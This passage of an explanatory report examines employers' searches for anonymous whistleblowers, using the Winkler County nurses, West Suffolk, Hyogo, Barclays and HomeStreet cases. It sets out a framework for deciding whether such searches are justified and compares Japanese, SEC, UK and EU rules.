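The chair, Sheila Childerhouse, resigned after the review appeared. The Bury Mercury reported that she took "personal accountability" for the failings. The executives left before Outram's findings were public, and it would be wrong to treat their departures as penalties for the search.

### How a Texas sheriff traced two nurses

In April 2009 Anne Mitchell and Vicki Galle, nurses at the small public hospital in Kermit, Texas, wrote anonymously to the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. According to The Texas Tribune, they believed that Dr. Rolando Arafiles was making poor surgical decisions and pressing patients to buy herbal supplements that he sold on the side. ABC News' *Nurse Whistle-Blower Not Guilty for Reporting Doctor* reports that Mitchell also said he had stitched a rubber tip to a patient's crushed finger,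 and that the state health department later called this inappropriate.

The nurses had sent their letter to an outside regulator, and their employer had no obvious way to get it. But the board's policy was to tell doctors about complaints against them. Arafiles then complained of harassment to the county sheriff, Robert Roberts, who was his friend and former heart patient.

Roberts wrote to the board asking for the complaint, which he said he needed for a criminal investigation. The board gave it to him and warned him that its contents were confidential. Inglis Opinion's *Whistle-blower nurses see justice in the end* quotes the passage that identified the writer. She wrote that she was reluctant to sign because of the economic climate and because she was "over 50, female" and had worked at the hospital since the 1980s. Only two nurses fitted that description. The local radio station KFYO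 reported instead that the documents the board gave Roberts included the nurses' names.

He then obtained a search warrant, seized the nurses' work computers and found the letter on one of them. The nurses had made two easy mistakes. They had written the letter on their employer's computer, and when they explained why they feared being identified, they had included details that identified them. They could not reasonably have expected the board to give their letter to a friend of the doctor they were complaining about.

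The hospital acted on the result of this search, though it had not carried it out. Its administrator, Stan Wiley, fired both nurses in June 2009, and Mitchell later alleged in a lawsuit that he gave no explanation. The county attorney, Scott Tidwell, charged the nurses with misuse of official information, a felony that carried up to ten years in prison.

Prosecutors dropped the charges against Galle before trial, and a jury acquitted Mitchell in February 2010. Colleen Carboy, a nurse and lawyer from the Dallas area, told The Texas Tribune that nurses would now have to ask themselves whether reporting was worth the risk to their families and careers. The acquittal did little to change this, since Mitchell had already lost her job and faced a possible prison sentence for months.

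The nurses sued the county, the hospital and other defendants for vindictive prosecution and for violating their right to free speech. In August 2010 the defendants agreed to pay the nurses a total of $750,000 without admitting liability, according to the Texas Nurses Association.

### The convictions in Texas

The state then prosecuted the people who had pursued the nurses. Wiley pleaded guilty in March 2011 to abuse of official capacity, a misdemeanour, and received 30 days in jail. He also agreed to testify against the other three, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Slap* (2011). *Slap* argued that he had done the most damage because he took away the nurses' livelihoods.

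The sheriff went on trial next. ABC13's *Retaliation trial for Texas sheriff starts* lists the charges as misuse of official information, retaliation and official oppression. The jury convicted him of all three. *Texas Sheriff Sentenced to Year in Jail for Retaliation Against Nurses*, from Becker's ASC, relies on a local television report and reports a sentence of 400 days in jail and four years of probation.

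A jury convicted Tidwell of the same three offences, including the one he had charged the nurses with. The Texas Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *Scott Tidwell v. The State of Texas* (2013). Its opinion records a sentence of ten years in prison, which the trial judge suspended in favour of ten years' probation, with 120 days' confinement and a $4,000 fine. The Center for Health Journalism had reported a fine of $6,000. Tidwell also lost his post as county attorney.

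The nurses had asked the medical board to look at whether Arafiles was practising safely. He stopped practising in Texas because of what he did to find them. He pleaded guilty to retaliation and misuse of official information, and gave up his medical licence as part of the deal, Fox News reported.

These consequences were unusually heavy because Roberts and Tidwell were public officials who had used a criminal investigation, a warrant and a prosecution against the nurses. Only a public servant can commit the crime of official oppression, so a manager at a private company who searched a work computer for the same letter would not have faced that charge.

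### The search for an official in Hyogo

In March 2024 a senior official of the Hyogo prefectural government circulated a document accusing the governor, Motohiko Saito, of harassing staff. The government identified the official as the writer and suspended him for three months. He died that July, before any outside body had examined how the government had treated him. The order of events does not show that the punishment caused his death.

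Saito considered the document defamatory and has denied that the search was illegal. The government later set up a panel of six lawyers. According to Jiji Press' *3rd-Party Panel Criticizes Hyogo Govt for Identifying Whistleblower*, the panel concluded in March 2025 that the official was a whistleblower and that the steps taken to identify him violated Japan's whistleblower protection law. This was before the amendment that expressly bans unjustified searches. The panel called Saito's involvement "extremely inappropriate". A committee of the prefectural assembly had separately found that the government's actions were very probably illegal.

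The panel also examined the original allegations. News organisations differ on how many cases of harassment it found, and Jiji Press reported that it recognised harassment in six of ten cases. Every count means the document was at least partly true, which undermines the claim that it was merely defamatory. As at Barclays, the person accused had judged for himself whether the report deserved protection, and he was badly placed to do so.

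In a separate dispute over the official's private data, Hiroshi Kamiwaki, a professor at Kobe Gakuin University, filed a criminal complaint in June 2025. He alleged that Chiaki Inomoto, then head of the general affairs department, had leaked private information from the official's computer to three assembly members in April 2024. He also alleged that Saito had ordered the leak and that the vice governor, Yasutaka Katayama, had approved it. If the leak happened as he described, it could have embarrassed the official without helping to show whether Saito had harassed anyone, as the official had alleged.

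Prosecutors decided in March 2026 not to indict any of the three, Jiji Press reported in *Hyogo Governor Not Indicted over Info Leak Case*. They cited insufficient suspicion for Saito and Katayama and chose a suspension of prosecution for Inomoto. Japanese prosecutors generally use a suspension when they think they could prove an offence but decide that the circumstances do not call for a trial. The decision concerned public servants' duty to keep information confidential and did not overturn the panel's finding that the search was illegal.

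Saito lost his office after the assembly passed a vote of no confidence in him in September 2024, but voters re-elected him two months later. He was still governor when the prosecutors announced their decision.

### The three searches compared

| | West Suffolk | Winkler County | Hyogo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Access logs, interviews, handwriting analysis, requests for fingerprints | Copy of the complaint from the regulator, personal details in the text, seized computers | Internal search by the prefectural government |
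| Did it find the writer? | No. Managers suspected Dr C, probably wrongly | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | Seven suspects, long sick leave and a 20-month disciplinary case for Dr C | Two dismissals and two felony charges | Suspension and an alleged leak of private data. The official died that July |
| Consequences for those who searched | Critical review, lower inspection rating, resignation of the chair | Four convictions, jail terms, $750,000 settlement | Finding of illegality, no indictment over the leak, governor ousted and re-elected |

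West Suffolk used the most elaborate forensic methods and made the worst identification. Its search, which used fingerprints and handwriting samples, led to a doctor who had been complaining under her own name all along, while Roberts needed only a careless sentence and a computer to identify a writer. The West Suffolk search failed, but it still harmed the staff involved.

In each place, someone with a stake in the allegations helped start or run the search. Arafiles asked his friend the sheriff to investigate. Saito was involved in the search for a man who had accused him. The director of workforce at West Suffolk had helped decide that Dr A could keep working, and then led the search for someone who called that decision a cover-up. Staley, too, had asked his security team to trace a person who questioned Staley's conduct.

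## Deciding whether an attempt to identify a reporter is justified

Staley could not have searched for the letter writer without Group Security, and the West Suffolk executives needed a colleague to interview their suspects. The person who receives a request to trace an author can often stop the search, but may have to answer quickly, and to someone senior. It helps to ask five questions in this order:

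1. Does the letter report wrongdoing or danger?
2. Does the person asking for the search have an interest in it?
3. What does that person need the author's name for?
4. Would a lesser step do?
5. Who decides, and what do they write down?

The order matters because people who want to trace an author usually have a sincere reason, as Staley did, and that reason can distract everyone from the first two questions.

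### Is it a report of wrongdoing or danger?

Whether an employer is justified in trying to identify a letter's author should depend on what the letter alleges, not on who seems to have written it or whether it looks true. Staley relied on his impressions of who wrote the letter and whether it was true, and according to the PRA he also thought it raised a hiring issue rather than a conduct issue. But Barclays' policy covered wrongdoing and unethical behaviour in general, including attempts to conceal them, and the letter questioned how the bank had recruited a senior executive.

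If the employer is unsure whether the letter is a report or an insulting note, it should treat it as a report. Mistaking a report for an insulting note may lead the employer to expose a reporter, which it cannot undo, while the opposite mistake only delays or prevents a search for the note's author.

Security staff do not have to classify the letter themselves. At Barclays, the director of the whistleblowing team normally classified such letters and could consult the head of the whistleblowing office about difficult cases. Security staff should ask that office directly how to classify the letter, rather than rely on the requester's account of what it said.

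### Does the person asking have an interest?

A requester has an interest if the letter accuses them, a friend or a relative, or criticises a decision they made. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, in its guide to the country's whistleblowing law, the *公益通報ハンドブック* (whistleblowing handbook), defines interested people as those who would lose out if the wrongdoing came to light, and certain relatives of the reporter or the accused. Employers must keep these people out of handling the report. If a connection emerges later, they must remove the person unless safeguards, such as monitoring by an impartial department, keep the process fair.

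A personal interest in the outcome does not prove that a request to identify the reporter is wrong. The accused person may be the first to notice that an allegation is impossible, for instance because they were abroad on the day in question. They can tell the investigators this, as any witness can, but they should not direct a search for the reporter.

The recipient therefore passes the request to the whistleblowing office and tells the requester so. If the requester is the chief executive, the office needs support from someone the chief executive does not manage. The handbook suggests outside directors or the company's auditors. At a British bank, that person could be the whistleblowers' champion.

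### What is the name for, and would a lesser step do?

The requester should be able to explain why the employer needs the reporter's name. Some reasons rule out the search immediately. Wanting to prove that the letter is malicious is circular, and wanting to stop further letters means putting pressure on the reporter. A better reason is something the employer is entitled to do and cannot do without the name. One test is to ask what the employer would do if it learned the name tomorrow. If it would only ask the reporter two questions, it needs a way to ask them, which doesn't require the name.

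The most useful step short of identifying the reporter is nearly always to investigate the allegation itself through records, inspections and witnesses. The employer can also write to the reporter. The handbook recommends asking anonymous reporters to use an email address that does not identify them, or setting up an outside hotline or chat system that withholds their names. An employer that has only a mailed letter could put up a notice inviting the reporter to call such a hotline.

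If none of this works and the employer still cannot check the allegation, it may close the case. Japanese employers must normally investigate reports, but according to the handbook, they may have good reason not to if they cannot reach the reporter and the facts are hard to confirm.

Investigators can also identify a reporter by accident. The handbook gives the example of a department with only one man or one woman, where mentioning the reporter's sex and department reveals who it is. Investigators should therefore question more people than they need to, and should not ask witnesses whether they wrote the letter or who they think did.

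### A knowingly false report

An employer that seeks to justify a search on the ground that an allegation was knowingly false must first show that it is untrue and that its author knew this. Barclays' July 2015 policy set a similar test. The whistleblowing office had to find a report both false and malicious before staff could trace and discipline its anonymous author. In practice, Group Compliance decided whether these grounds existed and directed any search.

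A finding of "unsubstantiated" does not meet this test. It means investigators did not find enough evidence to support the allegation, which can happen because the allegation is false, the evidence is gone or the letter was too vague. Suppose an anonymous letter accuses a manager of taking cash from a safe on a Tuesday. If there is no footage or witness, the allegation is unsubstantiated. If the manager was in hospital all that day, it is false, but even this finding would not show malice, because the writer may have got the day wrong.

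When Staley restarted the search at Barclays, even "unsubstantiated" was only a provisional view. The whistleblowing office did not reach that finding until September 2016, more than five weeks after the search had ended, and did not close the cases until January 2017. It also said it had identified "nothing untoward", which was a conclusion about the hiring, not the author's honesty. If the author worked elsewhere, as Staley thought, Barclays could not have disciplined them anyway.

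Critics can fairly object that such a strict test is almost impossible to meet, because investigators can rarely prove malice without knowing who the author is. When they can't, a person who was falsely accused has no one to hold responsible. But this narrow exception still covers the worst cases, because the letter itself is sometimes enough evidence. An author who attaches a forged invoice, or describes in detail a meeting that never took place, has probably lied knowingly.

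A reporter's dislike of the accused is not enough to justify an attempt to identify the reporter, since people with grudges often notice real wrongdoing. Japanese law does not protect reports made for a wrongful purpose, but the handbook interprets this narrowly. A reporter may resent the employer, want an advantage in a negotiation or hope for a reward without having a wrongful purpose.

Abusive reports are a burden. In *改正法が残した課題*, a lecture on the problems that Japan's amended law leaves open, Endo (2026) names abusive reports as one of these problems and notes many complaints that staff who handle reports are exhausted. Identifying reporters would do little to relieve these staff, because they would have to investigate each report thoroughly before they could call it knowingly false.

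### A threat to someone's safety

If an anonymous letter threatens a person, the employer must show that the threat is credible, for example because it names a target, place or time. The employer should then give the letter to the police, who can trace the author without telling the people the letter accuses. A letter suggesting that its author may attempt suicide also justifies an urgent effort to identify them, but the name should go to someone who can help, not to the author's managers.

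The word "threat" is easy to apply too broadly. Someone told a US postal inspector that the Barclays letter was a threat to the bank, when the bank risked only embarrassment and some difficulty in recruiting. A threat should count as a ground for identifying a reporter only if it involves physical harm to people.

A letter that warns of a danger is different, because its author is not the source of the danger. If the letter says that a boiler is about to fail, the employer should shut down the boiler. The employer needs the author's help only if it cannot tell which boiler the letter refers to, and it can start by asking for that help in a way that lets the author stay anonymous.

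### A breach of patient or customer privacy

The employer must first show that somebody passed on private information without permission and that the author of the report could not have learned it properly. A nurse who treated a patient can know what went wrong without breaking into records. The employer must also explain how knowing the author's name would help limit the damage. It usually doesn't need the name to warn the patient, secure the records or ask the recipient to return any copies.

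The main argument against searching for a reporter because of a privacy breach is that the breach is an easy pretext. At West Suffolk the breach was a better reason to search than malice, but the search soon turned towards people who had complained about the anaesthetist. Before approving an inquiry, the decision-maker should ask whether the employer would have investigated the same people in the same way if the information had leaked without a complaint. An inquiry into a data breach covers everyone who could have taken the data, so singling out people who share the reporter's opinions turns it into a search for a critic.

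Reporters also have a duty under Japanese law to try not to harm other people's legitimate interests. The handbook gives patients' names and medical histories as examples of information that could cause such harm. But the duty is only to try, and the handbook does not present a failure to meet it as a reason for tracing the reporter.

### Theft of secrets

The employer should identify exactly which document or data left the company, show that the reporter had no right to take it, and explain what harm its release could do apart from exposing misconduct. A "confidential" label proves very little, since companies put one on most documents.

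Evidence of wrongdoing is usually also confidential, so a search for the person who took it will often find only the reporter. The handbook warns reporters against passing on trade secrets unrelated to their report. The word "unrelated" matters because secret test results may be a reporter's only way to prove a dangerous defect.

### The need for more facts, and Japan's "justifiable reason"

Japan's amended Whistleblower Protection Act took effect on 1 December 2026. *Key Upcoming Changes to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act* (Abe, Johns and Fukazawa, 2025) explains that the Act bans attempts to discover a reporter's identity unless legitimate grounds exist. Neither the relevant article of the Act nor the official guidelines, which the government revised on 31 March 2026, define such grounds. Japan's official guidance gives a request for more facts as its example, and this is the easiest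 ground to defend.

The handbook, which summarises the guidelines and the official commentary on them, states that tracing is not allowed in principle and that a justifiable reason exists only in limited cases. Its example has several parts:

- The report is anonymous.
- The employer cannot carry out the necessary investigation, or put things right, without establishing a detail such as the situation in which the reporter noticed the wrongdoing.
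- The person who asks is one of the employer's designated handlers, who have a legal duty to keep the reporter's identity secret.
- The handler asks for information that could reveal who the reporter is, as part of dealing with the report.

In the example, a handler asks a question, which the reporter can refuse to answer. The example does not mention fingerprints, access logs or postal records, and an employer would need a separate justification for using them.

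Neither the Barclays nor the West Suffolk search would have fitted the example. At Barclays, Staley was not handling the report, and the whistleblowing office was completing its investigation without the author's name. The West Suffolk executives had dropped the allegation about the anaesthetist, so they could not have argued that they needed the author's help to investigate it.

Even a question from the person handling a report puts pressure on the reporter, who may feel the employer will ignore the report unless they give up their anonymity. The handler should therefore explain which fact is missing and why it matters, accept a partial answer, and make clear that the reporter may refuse. Asking "Which week did you see this?" is often enough, and reveals much less about the reporter than asking "What were you doing there?"

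In Japan, people who go to the press are legally protected against dismissal only if they have reasonable grounds for the allegation, but the ban on tracing them applies even without such grounds. The ban covers only reports about a breach of one of 509 listed laws, made by someone in one of the groups named in the Act. The official commentary encourages employers to treat other reports in a similar way.

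### Who decides, and what do they write down?

The whistleblowing office should decide whether a search for the letter's author is justified. If the letter concerns that office or the company's leaders, an independent director should decide instead. Whoever approves a search should send written instructions directly to the security team, so that an executive cannot start one merely by saying it has clearance, as Staley did.

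The record of the decision should state who asked for the search, whether they had a personal interest in the outcome, what the report alleges, which ground for identifying the reporter applies, what evidence supports that ground, and what less intrusive steps the employer has tried. An approval should specify one method, an end date and the few people who may learn the name, excluding the accused person and the reporter's managers. Refusals should also be recorded so that a later request is not mistaken for the first.

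In *意見書*, a written opinion for the Hyogo assembly committee that examined the governor's conduct, law professor Nomura urged the committee to consider whether an act was unlawful separately from whether it was appropriate, and to avoid judging with hindsight. A decision-maker should likewise answer both questions, since a lawful search can still be a bad idea. Notes written on the day also give later reviewers some protection against hindsight, because they show what the decision-maker knew.

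The record may help someone identify the reporter, so only a few people should be able to open it, and the system should log each time they do. Everyone in the organisation should be able to read the procedure. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the revised Japanese guidelines require employers to tell staff how they prevent attempts to identify reporters and how they exclude people with conflicts of interest.

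### A safety warning with a stolen trade secret

Suppose a battery manufacturer learns that someone has anonymously emailed a journalist to say that one of the company's batteries can catch fire while charging. The sender attached internal test results that prove it, along with the formula for a new coating, which is unrelated to the fires and would be very valuable to a competitor. The head of product development asks the security team to find the sender.

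The email reports a danger, and the head of product development approved the battery for sale, so the request goes to the whistleblowing office. The test results don't justify tracing anyone, because they are the evidence for the warning. The formula might justify it, because the company has a legitimate interest in knowing who else has the formula. But the same person sent both, so a search for whoever took the formula is also a search for the reporter. Barclays had a similar problem with its two letters.

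The office should refuse the search for now. The company can stop selling the battery, ask the journalist not to publish the formula, restrict access to the original, and ask the sender in writing whether anyone else has a copy. The head of product development could object that by the time these steps fail, a competitor may have the formula for good. This concern is serious, and the office should change its answer if there are signs that the formula has been sold, such as an approach from a competitor who knows it. An outside investigator could then trace the copies and tell the company where they went, without naming the sender unless the evidence showed that the sender had sold the formula.

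If the coating turned out to cause the fires, the formula would become evidence too, and the case for a search would be much weaker.

### An author who claims to be an outsider

In another invented case, a food company receives a letter signed "a worried customer". It says that staff at a cold store have been copying old temperature readings instead of taking new ones. The operations director points out that the company's whistleblowing policy covers only employees, and wants to trace the customer.

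Customers do not normally see temperature records in a cold store, so the author may well be an employee posing as a customer. The company cannot check this by tracing the author without risking exposing someone whom the policy protects. Even if only one in five such letters came from an employee, a company that routinely traced the writers would soon expose some of its own staff. The Barclays whistleblowing office avoided this problem by treating internal and external reports alike.

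The author could also be an outsider whom the law protects. The Japanese Act covers freelancers, people who left within the past year, and the staff of suppliers, cleaning firms and other businesses that work for the company. A driver who delivers to the cold store could qualify, but an ordinary customer would not.

Not searching for the letter writer does give a competitor some freedom to smear the company safely, as the operations director might object, but the company can check the accusation whoever made it. If the accusation proves to be a deliberate lie, the company can then consider a search. If the author really is a customer, the company has little use for the name, since it cannot discipline customers. The whistleblowing office should compare the handwritten readings with the refrigeration system's data instead of trying to identify the letter writer.

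## Finding the rule that an attempt breaks

An employer can try to identify a whistleblower without good reason and still not break the law. Most whistleblowing laws forbid retaliation, so they apply only once the employer has dismissed, disciplined or otherwise harmed someone. The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act, for example, has no provision on attempts to identify the whistleblower.

Four kinds of rule can apply to an employer's search for a whistleblower. Japan now bans such searches. The SEC forbids anyone to impede reports to its staff, and has used this rule against a company that tried to identify a suspected whistleblower. UK financial regulators relied on a general duty of care when they fined Staley. The European Union protects the confidentiality of reports and requires penalties for hindering them, but these rules may not cover an employer that never knew the whistleblower's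 name.

### Japan's ban on searches

Under Article 11-3 of Japan's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), a business must not, without justifiable grounds, demand a whistleblower's identity "or conduct any other act for the purpose of identifying a whistleblower". The quotation comes from the government translation published by Japanese Law Translation, which includes the 2025 amendment.

The ban binds the business, not the manager who orders the search. It applies to the reporter's employer and to businesses that use the reporter's services through an agency, a freelance contract or a supplier. Under the Act, a business with 300 or fewer workers need only try to appoint staff to handle reports and set up a reporting system, but the ban on searches applies to it in full.

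To prove a violation, someone must show that the employer acted in order to identify a whistleblower. A failed search counts, because the ban depends on the employer's purpose and not on the result. But purpose may be hard to prove if the employer says it checked access logs to investigate a data breach.

An unsigned letter may also not show whether its author belongs to one of the groups the Act protects, so the author might have to come forward to prove that the search for them was illegal.

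The Act's criminal penalties do not apply to the search, since none of the penalty articles refers to Article 11-3. A person who dismisses or disciplines a reporter for making a report faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen, and the company faces a fine of up to 30 million yen. A designated handler who leaks a reporter's identity faces a fine of up to 300,000 yen.

The Consumer Affairs Agency, which administers the Act, has no direct power over searches either. It can enforce only the duties to designate handlers and to run a proper reporting system. It might still deal with a search indirectly, because under the revised guidelines a reporting system should include measures against searches. If senior managers organised one, the agency could treat the system as inadequate and recommend changes. If a business with more than 300 workers ignored the recommendation without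 good reason, the agency could name it publicly. But it could not order the business to comply, because it can give orders only about the designation of handlers.

The agency can do even less about public bodies. The ban appears to bind them, but the Act exempts national and local governments from the agency's enforcement powers, so the agency could do nothing about another search like the one in Hyogo.

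In practice, enforcement may depend on the reporter going to court. The Act creates no specific claim over an employer's search for a reporter's identity, but a reporter who sues for damages could cite the ban as evidence that the employer acted wrongfully.

A reporter who loses their job after a search is in a stronger position. If an employer dismisses or disciplines someone within a year of an internal report, the law presumes that the report was the reason. For a report to an authority or the press, the year starts when the employer learns of it. An employer that says it never knew who wrote an anonymous letter would therefore have to show another reason for the dismissal. The presumption does not cover most public servants.

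The ban is too new for courts to have interpreted it. It protects people who reported before it took effect, so an employer cannot now start looking for the author of a letter it received in 2025.

Baker McKenzie's *Japan*, a summary of the amendment for employers, advises companies to explicitly prohibit searches for whistleblowers in their whistleblowing policies and to cover the prohibition in training. This would partly make up for the Act's lack of penalties for such searches, because a company can discipline a manager who breaks its policy.

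### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

The United States has no comparable general ban. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since August 2011, instead protects communication with the SEC. Under the rule, as quoted in the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), no person may "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly with" SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The rule gives enforcing a confidentiality agreement as an example and does not mention searches for a whistleblower's identity.

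In January 2017, the SEC applied the rule to a company's search for a whistleblower. HomeStreet, a financial company in Seattle, had made about 20 fixed-rate commercial loans and used interest rate swaps to offset changes in their value. It could use an accounting method that made its reported income less volatile only while the value of each swap and its loan moved closely together, which it had to test every quarter. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of HomeStreet, Inc. and Darrell van Amen* (2017), the treasury department altered the test calculations 64 times between 2011 and 2014 so that the loans and swaps would pass.

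In October 2014 a junior treasury employee refused to make another change. He and two colleagues reported their concern to human resources and an executive, whom the SEC calls Executive A. The four then took it to senior management and asked for an independent investigation. HomeStreet's board set up a special committee, and that November the company disclosed the errors in a public filing. All four had left by the end of June 2015, but the SEC did not say why.

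### How HomeStreet looked for the reporter

In April 2015 the SEC's enforcement staff asked HomeStreet for documents about the accounting. The company assumed that someone had tipped off the SEC and began trying to find out who. It may have been wrong, since the SEC could have learned of the errors from the company's own filing five months earlier. The SEC has not said whether anyone had reported the errors.

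Only one of the three treasury employees was still at the company. A senior executive asked him whether he had gone to the SEC and, when he said no, whether he knew who had. At the employee's exit interview, another senior executive said he believed he knew who had "done this" to the company. That executive then called Executive A to his office and asked whether he was the whistleblower or knew who was. Executive A said no to both.

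After Executive A left HomeStreet, the SEC asked him for information and he hired a lawyer. HomeStreet had agreed to advance his legal costs within 20 days of receiving the invoices. In October, with bills for July and August still unpaid, the company's lawyer questioned whether the agreement entitled a whistleblower to the money. The company's lawyer offered to drop the issue if Executive A confirmed that he had not prompted the investigation.

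Executive A's lawyer refused to give the assurance and warned that withholding the money from someone for talking to the SEC would almost certainly break Rule 21F-17. HomeStreet's lawyer asked twice more on 27 October, without success. The company paid in full the next day, so it delayed the payment but never finally refused it. It also paid the legal costs of several other witnesses without asking whether they had reported anything.

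HomeStreet said it wanted to identify the whistleblower to understand the SEC's investigation. HomeStreet would have learned little from the name about the accounting, which its own board committee had already examined.

### What the SEC had to prove

The SEC did not know of anyone who had stayed silent because of HomeStreet's questions, but it found a breach because the company had tried to identify a suspected whistleblower and had suggested that it could refuse to pay that person's legal costs. Under this reasoning, a company can break the rule even if its search fails, and the SEC does not have to show that a whistleblower existed. The rule also protected Executive A, who had consistently denied being the whistleblower.

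It is less clear whether the questions alone would have broken the rule, since the SEC described them together with the pressure over money. An employer that secretly reads access logs could argue that it impedes nobody, because a search cannot deter people who don't know about it. The SEC could answer that such a search could help the employer retaliate, and that staff often find out. HomeStreet did not test either argument, because it settled without admitting or denying the findings. Those findings do not bind any other company.

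HomeStreet's $500,000 penalty covered its search for the whistleblower, inaccurate accounting records, weak accounting controls, and severance agreements in which departing staff gave up any reward for reporting to the SEC. The company used these agreements at least twice in April 2016, a year after the SEC first asked for documents. The SEC did not say how much of the penalty was for the search. The treasurer, Darrell van Amen, paid $20,000 for his part in the accounting, and the SEC charged no individual over the search.

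Jina Choi, then director of the SEC's San Francisco office, said in the agency's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017) that companies "are severely missing the point" if they concentrate on finding a whistleblower instead of finding out whether anyone broke the law. Her criticism does not quite fit HomeStreet, which had investigated the accounting and disclosed the errors before it started looking for the whistleblower. An employer can respond to an allegation and still break the rule by trying to identify the person who made it.

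### The rule in 2025 and 2026

In the closest recent case, the SEC found in January 2025 that Two Sigma, an investment manager, had required departing staff to state in their separation agreements that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC reasoned that this could identify whistleblowers and deprive them of payments. Someone who had complained would have had to lie, or refuse to sign and risk losing the money. Two Sigma was in effect asking everyone who left much the same question that HomeStreet had asked Executive A.

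In May 2026 Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 because about 148 departing employees had signed away their right to SEC awards. The SEC again knew of nobody who had kept quiet as a result. Neither company had tried to trace the source of a particular report, so these cases do not show whether a secret search would break the rule.

They do show that the SEC still enforces the rule, although it is bringing fewer cases overall. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 SEC enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, after a continued decline. The SEC's leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes about 27,000 tips and more than $60 million in awards, but no cases against employers for impeding reports.

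Rule 21F-17 applies to anyone who impedes any individual, so it can protect outsiders as well as employees. But it covers only communication with the SEC about possible breaches of securities law. It would have been hard to apply to the Barclays search, even though part of that search took place in the United States, because the letters went to the bank and concerned the hiring of an executive.

### The UK duty of care

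The two UK regulators found that Staley had broken Individual Conduct Rule 2, which requires people to act with due skill, care and diligence. Neither charged him with breaking a whistleblowing rule. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, this was the regulators' first case under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes senior people at financial firms personally answerable for how they do their jobs.

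Timing probably explains part of the choice, because the search ended before the wider whistleblowing rules of September 2016 took effect. Until then, the FCA had only guidance that reminded firms of the Public Interest Disclosure Act and encouraged them to adopt suitable procedures. The PRA required firms to give employees an independent channel for reporting breaches, and Barclays had a whistleblowing office.

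Staley believed the first letter came from an outsider. That belief would have been a good defence under rules written for employees, but it was a much weaker defence against a charge of carelessness, because a careful chief executive would have checked whether the whistleblowing office agreed. The PRA added that, because the rules were changing, a chief executive in his position should have been particularly sensitive to whistleblowing issues.

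The regulators did not say they chose the duty of care because of the dates, and they might have used it even if the search had taken place later. The September rules require firms to have whistleblowing arrangements, but do not expressly forbid an executive to search for a whistleblower. If Staley had ordered the same search in October 2016, the regulators could have asked whether Barclays' arrangements were effective, but they would probably still have needed a conduct rule to act against him personally.

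Under Rule 2, the regulators compared Staley with a reasonable chief executive in the same circumstances. They did not have to prove that he meant harm, that he knew the policy protected the writer, or that the search had deterred anyone. They could find a breach even though the search failed, because the failings they relied on, such as his conflict of interest, did not depend on its success.

Rule 2 requires care, so it is weaker than a ban. An executive with no personal stake in the letter might consult the whistleblowing office, get its written approval, record the reasons and then order a search. That executive could well satisfy the rule even if the search was a bad idea and frightened the staff.

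The required level of care also depends on a person's role. The PRA expected more of Staley than of other employees because he was chief executive. A member of the security team who believed his claim to have clearance would have had a better defence than Staley did.

### The EU's confidentiality rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, sets rules that member states must put into national law, so employers answer to national authorities and courts, and penalties vary by country. The directive does not expressly ban attempts to identify whistleblowers. Companies with 50 or more workers generally have to run an internal reporting channel, but each state decides whether they must accept anonymous reports.

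Article 16 restricts knowledge of a reporter's identity to the staff authorised to receive or follow up reports, unless the reporter explicitly consents or an official investigation or court case requires disclosure. The same restriction covers any other information that could reveal who the reporter is. Article 23 requires states to penalise people who breach this duty of confidentiality, retaliate, bring vexatious legal proceedings against a reporter, or hinder or try to hinder reporting.

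These provisions work well for confidential reports. If a manager persuades a handler to reveal a whistleblower's name, the handler has breached Article 16 and national law must provide a penalty. If the report was anonymous, the employer never had a name to disclose, so the directive is harder to apply to its search for the whistleblower.

The best argument for covering such an employer is that a report can contain clues to its author's identity. Suppose an anonymous letter reaches a company's reporting office, and a handler gives the envelope to the security team to trace the postmark. The handler does not know who wrote the letter but has passed on information from which others might work it out. If the security team has no authority to follow up reports, this looks like a breach of Article 16, even if the team never identifies the author.

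If the author instead posts the letter to the chief executive, as a cautious whistleblower might, the argument is weaker because the letter has not passed through the reporting office and nobody authorised to handle reports has disclosed anything. If the chief executive then has the security team compare the letter with the company's printing records, it is unclear who has broken confidentiality.

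A prosecutor could instead argue, much as the SEC did against HomeStreet, that the search hindered reporting. But the author has already reported by the time the search begins, so the prosecutor would need to show that the search hindered, or was meant to hinder, another report by the author or someone else. Evidence such as Staley's wish to prevent more allegations would help.

The directive's ban on retaliation also covers threats and attempts, and it protects anonymous reporters who are later identified. But trying to identify a reporter is not an attempt to retaliate unless the employer intends to punish them.

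A failed search that uses only the employer's own records may therefore fall outside both articles. The directive sets minimum standards that countries can exceed, so a lawyer advising on such a search would have to check the national law.

### The gaps that remain

The four routes leave different people unprotected:

| | Japan's ban | SEC Rule 21F-17 | UK duty of care | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
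| Who must comply | Businesses, and apparently public bodies | Anyone | Senior managers and some other staff of financial firms | Employers and individuals, under national law |
| Does it protect outsiders? | Only some, such as freelancers and suppliers' staff | Yes | It can | Only those who learned of the breach through work |
| Does it cover reports to the press? | Some | Not on their own | It can | Confidentiality rules offer little help |
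| Does a failed search count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Who enforces it? | Mainly the courts | The SEC | The FCA and PRA | National authorities and courts |

An ordinary customer who discovers a danger has little protection under the Japanese or EU rules. Rule 21F-17 would help only if the customer might also report a securities law violation to the SEC. This gap can also hurt employees, because an employer can say it was looking for a customer and thought no rule applied.

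People who go to the press are in a similar position. A company that looks for a journalist's source does not break Rule 21F-17 unless its search also impedes reports to the SEC, and few newspaper stories about dangerous products or bad medical care involve securities law. The EU directive protects some people who go public from retaliation, but its confidentiality duty applies mainly to staff who handle reports and does not clearly stop an employer from checking who opened a leaked file.

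None of these rules applied to West Suffolk Hospital's search for the writer of an anonymous letter about a patient's death. The hospital was not a financial firm, and the letter did not concern securities. The EU adopted its directive only in October 2019, when the hospital was already giving up on the fingerprints, and the UK left before member states had to apply it. The official review severely criticised the search but did not identify a rule that expressly forbade it.

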